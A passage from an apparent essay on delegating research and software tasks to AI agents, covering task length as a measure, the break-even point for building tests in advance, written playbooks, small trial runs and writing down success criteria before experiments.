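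Length can also be a misleading measure for very long tasks. According to a reply to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, agents do well on these tasks partly because the work is easy to split up and delegate. A year-long project might then consist mostly of pieces that take a few days each. Length is therefore most useful for comparing tasks of the same kind, such as migrating a small model and a large one.

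### Changing a task's properties

Researchers can lower the checking cost by preparing a test in advance. Wei compares this to having the answer key for a maths competition. If building the test takes $B$ hours and cuts the checking time per task from $c_0$ to $c_1$, it saves time once the number of tasks exceeds

$$\frac{B}{c_0 - c_1}$$

Suppose a researcher spends ten hours building a test that cuts checking from 60 minutes to 10 per task (invented numbers). She recovers those ten hours after 12 tasks, so the test is worthwhile for an evaluation script that her group changes every week, but probably not for a single plot. This calculation includes only her checking time, so she can recover the hours sooner if the test also gives the agent quick feedback.

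Researchers can also write down local knowledge for agents to use. In Google's model migrations, written playbooks and a planner made the agents' output much more complete. Redwood Research spent one to two hours writing guidance for its large software projects and reused much of it on other tasks. But researchers have to keep the notes up to date, and agents can rely on them too much, as some did with summaries of data files.

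A small trial run can give faster feedback and reduce the money lost to mistakes. Training for five minutes will expose a broken data loader before the researcher pays for a three-week run, but it won't expose a problem that appears only in a large model.

Choosing experiments is harder to change in these ways because nobody can write a test for whether a question is worth a year's work. A group can still specify part of the decision by writing down, before an experiment starts, how large a gain would justify continuing and which comparison would count against the idea. An agent can then report whether the result meets those conditions, and people can decide whether the conditions were right.
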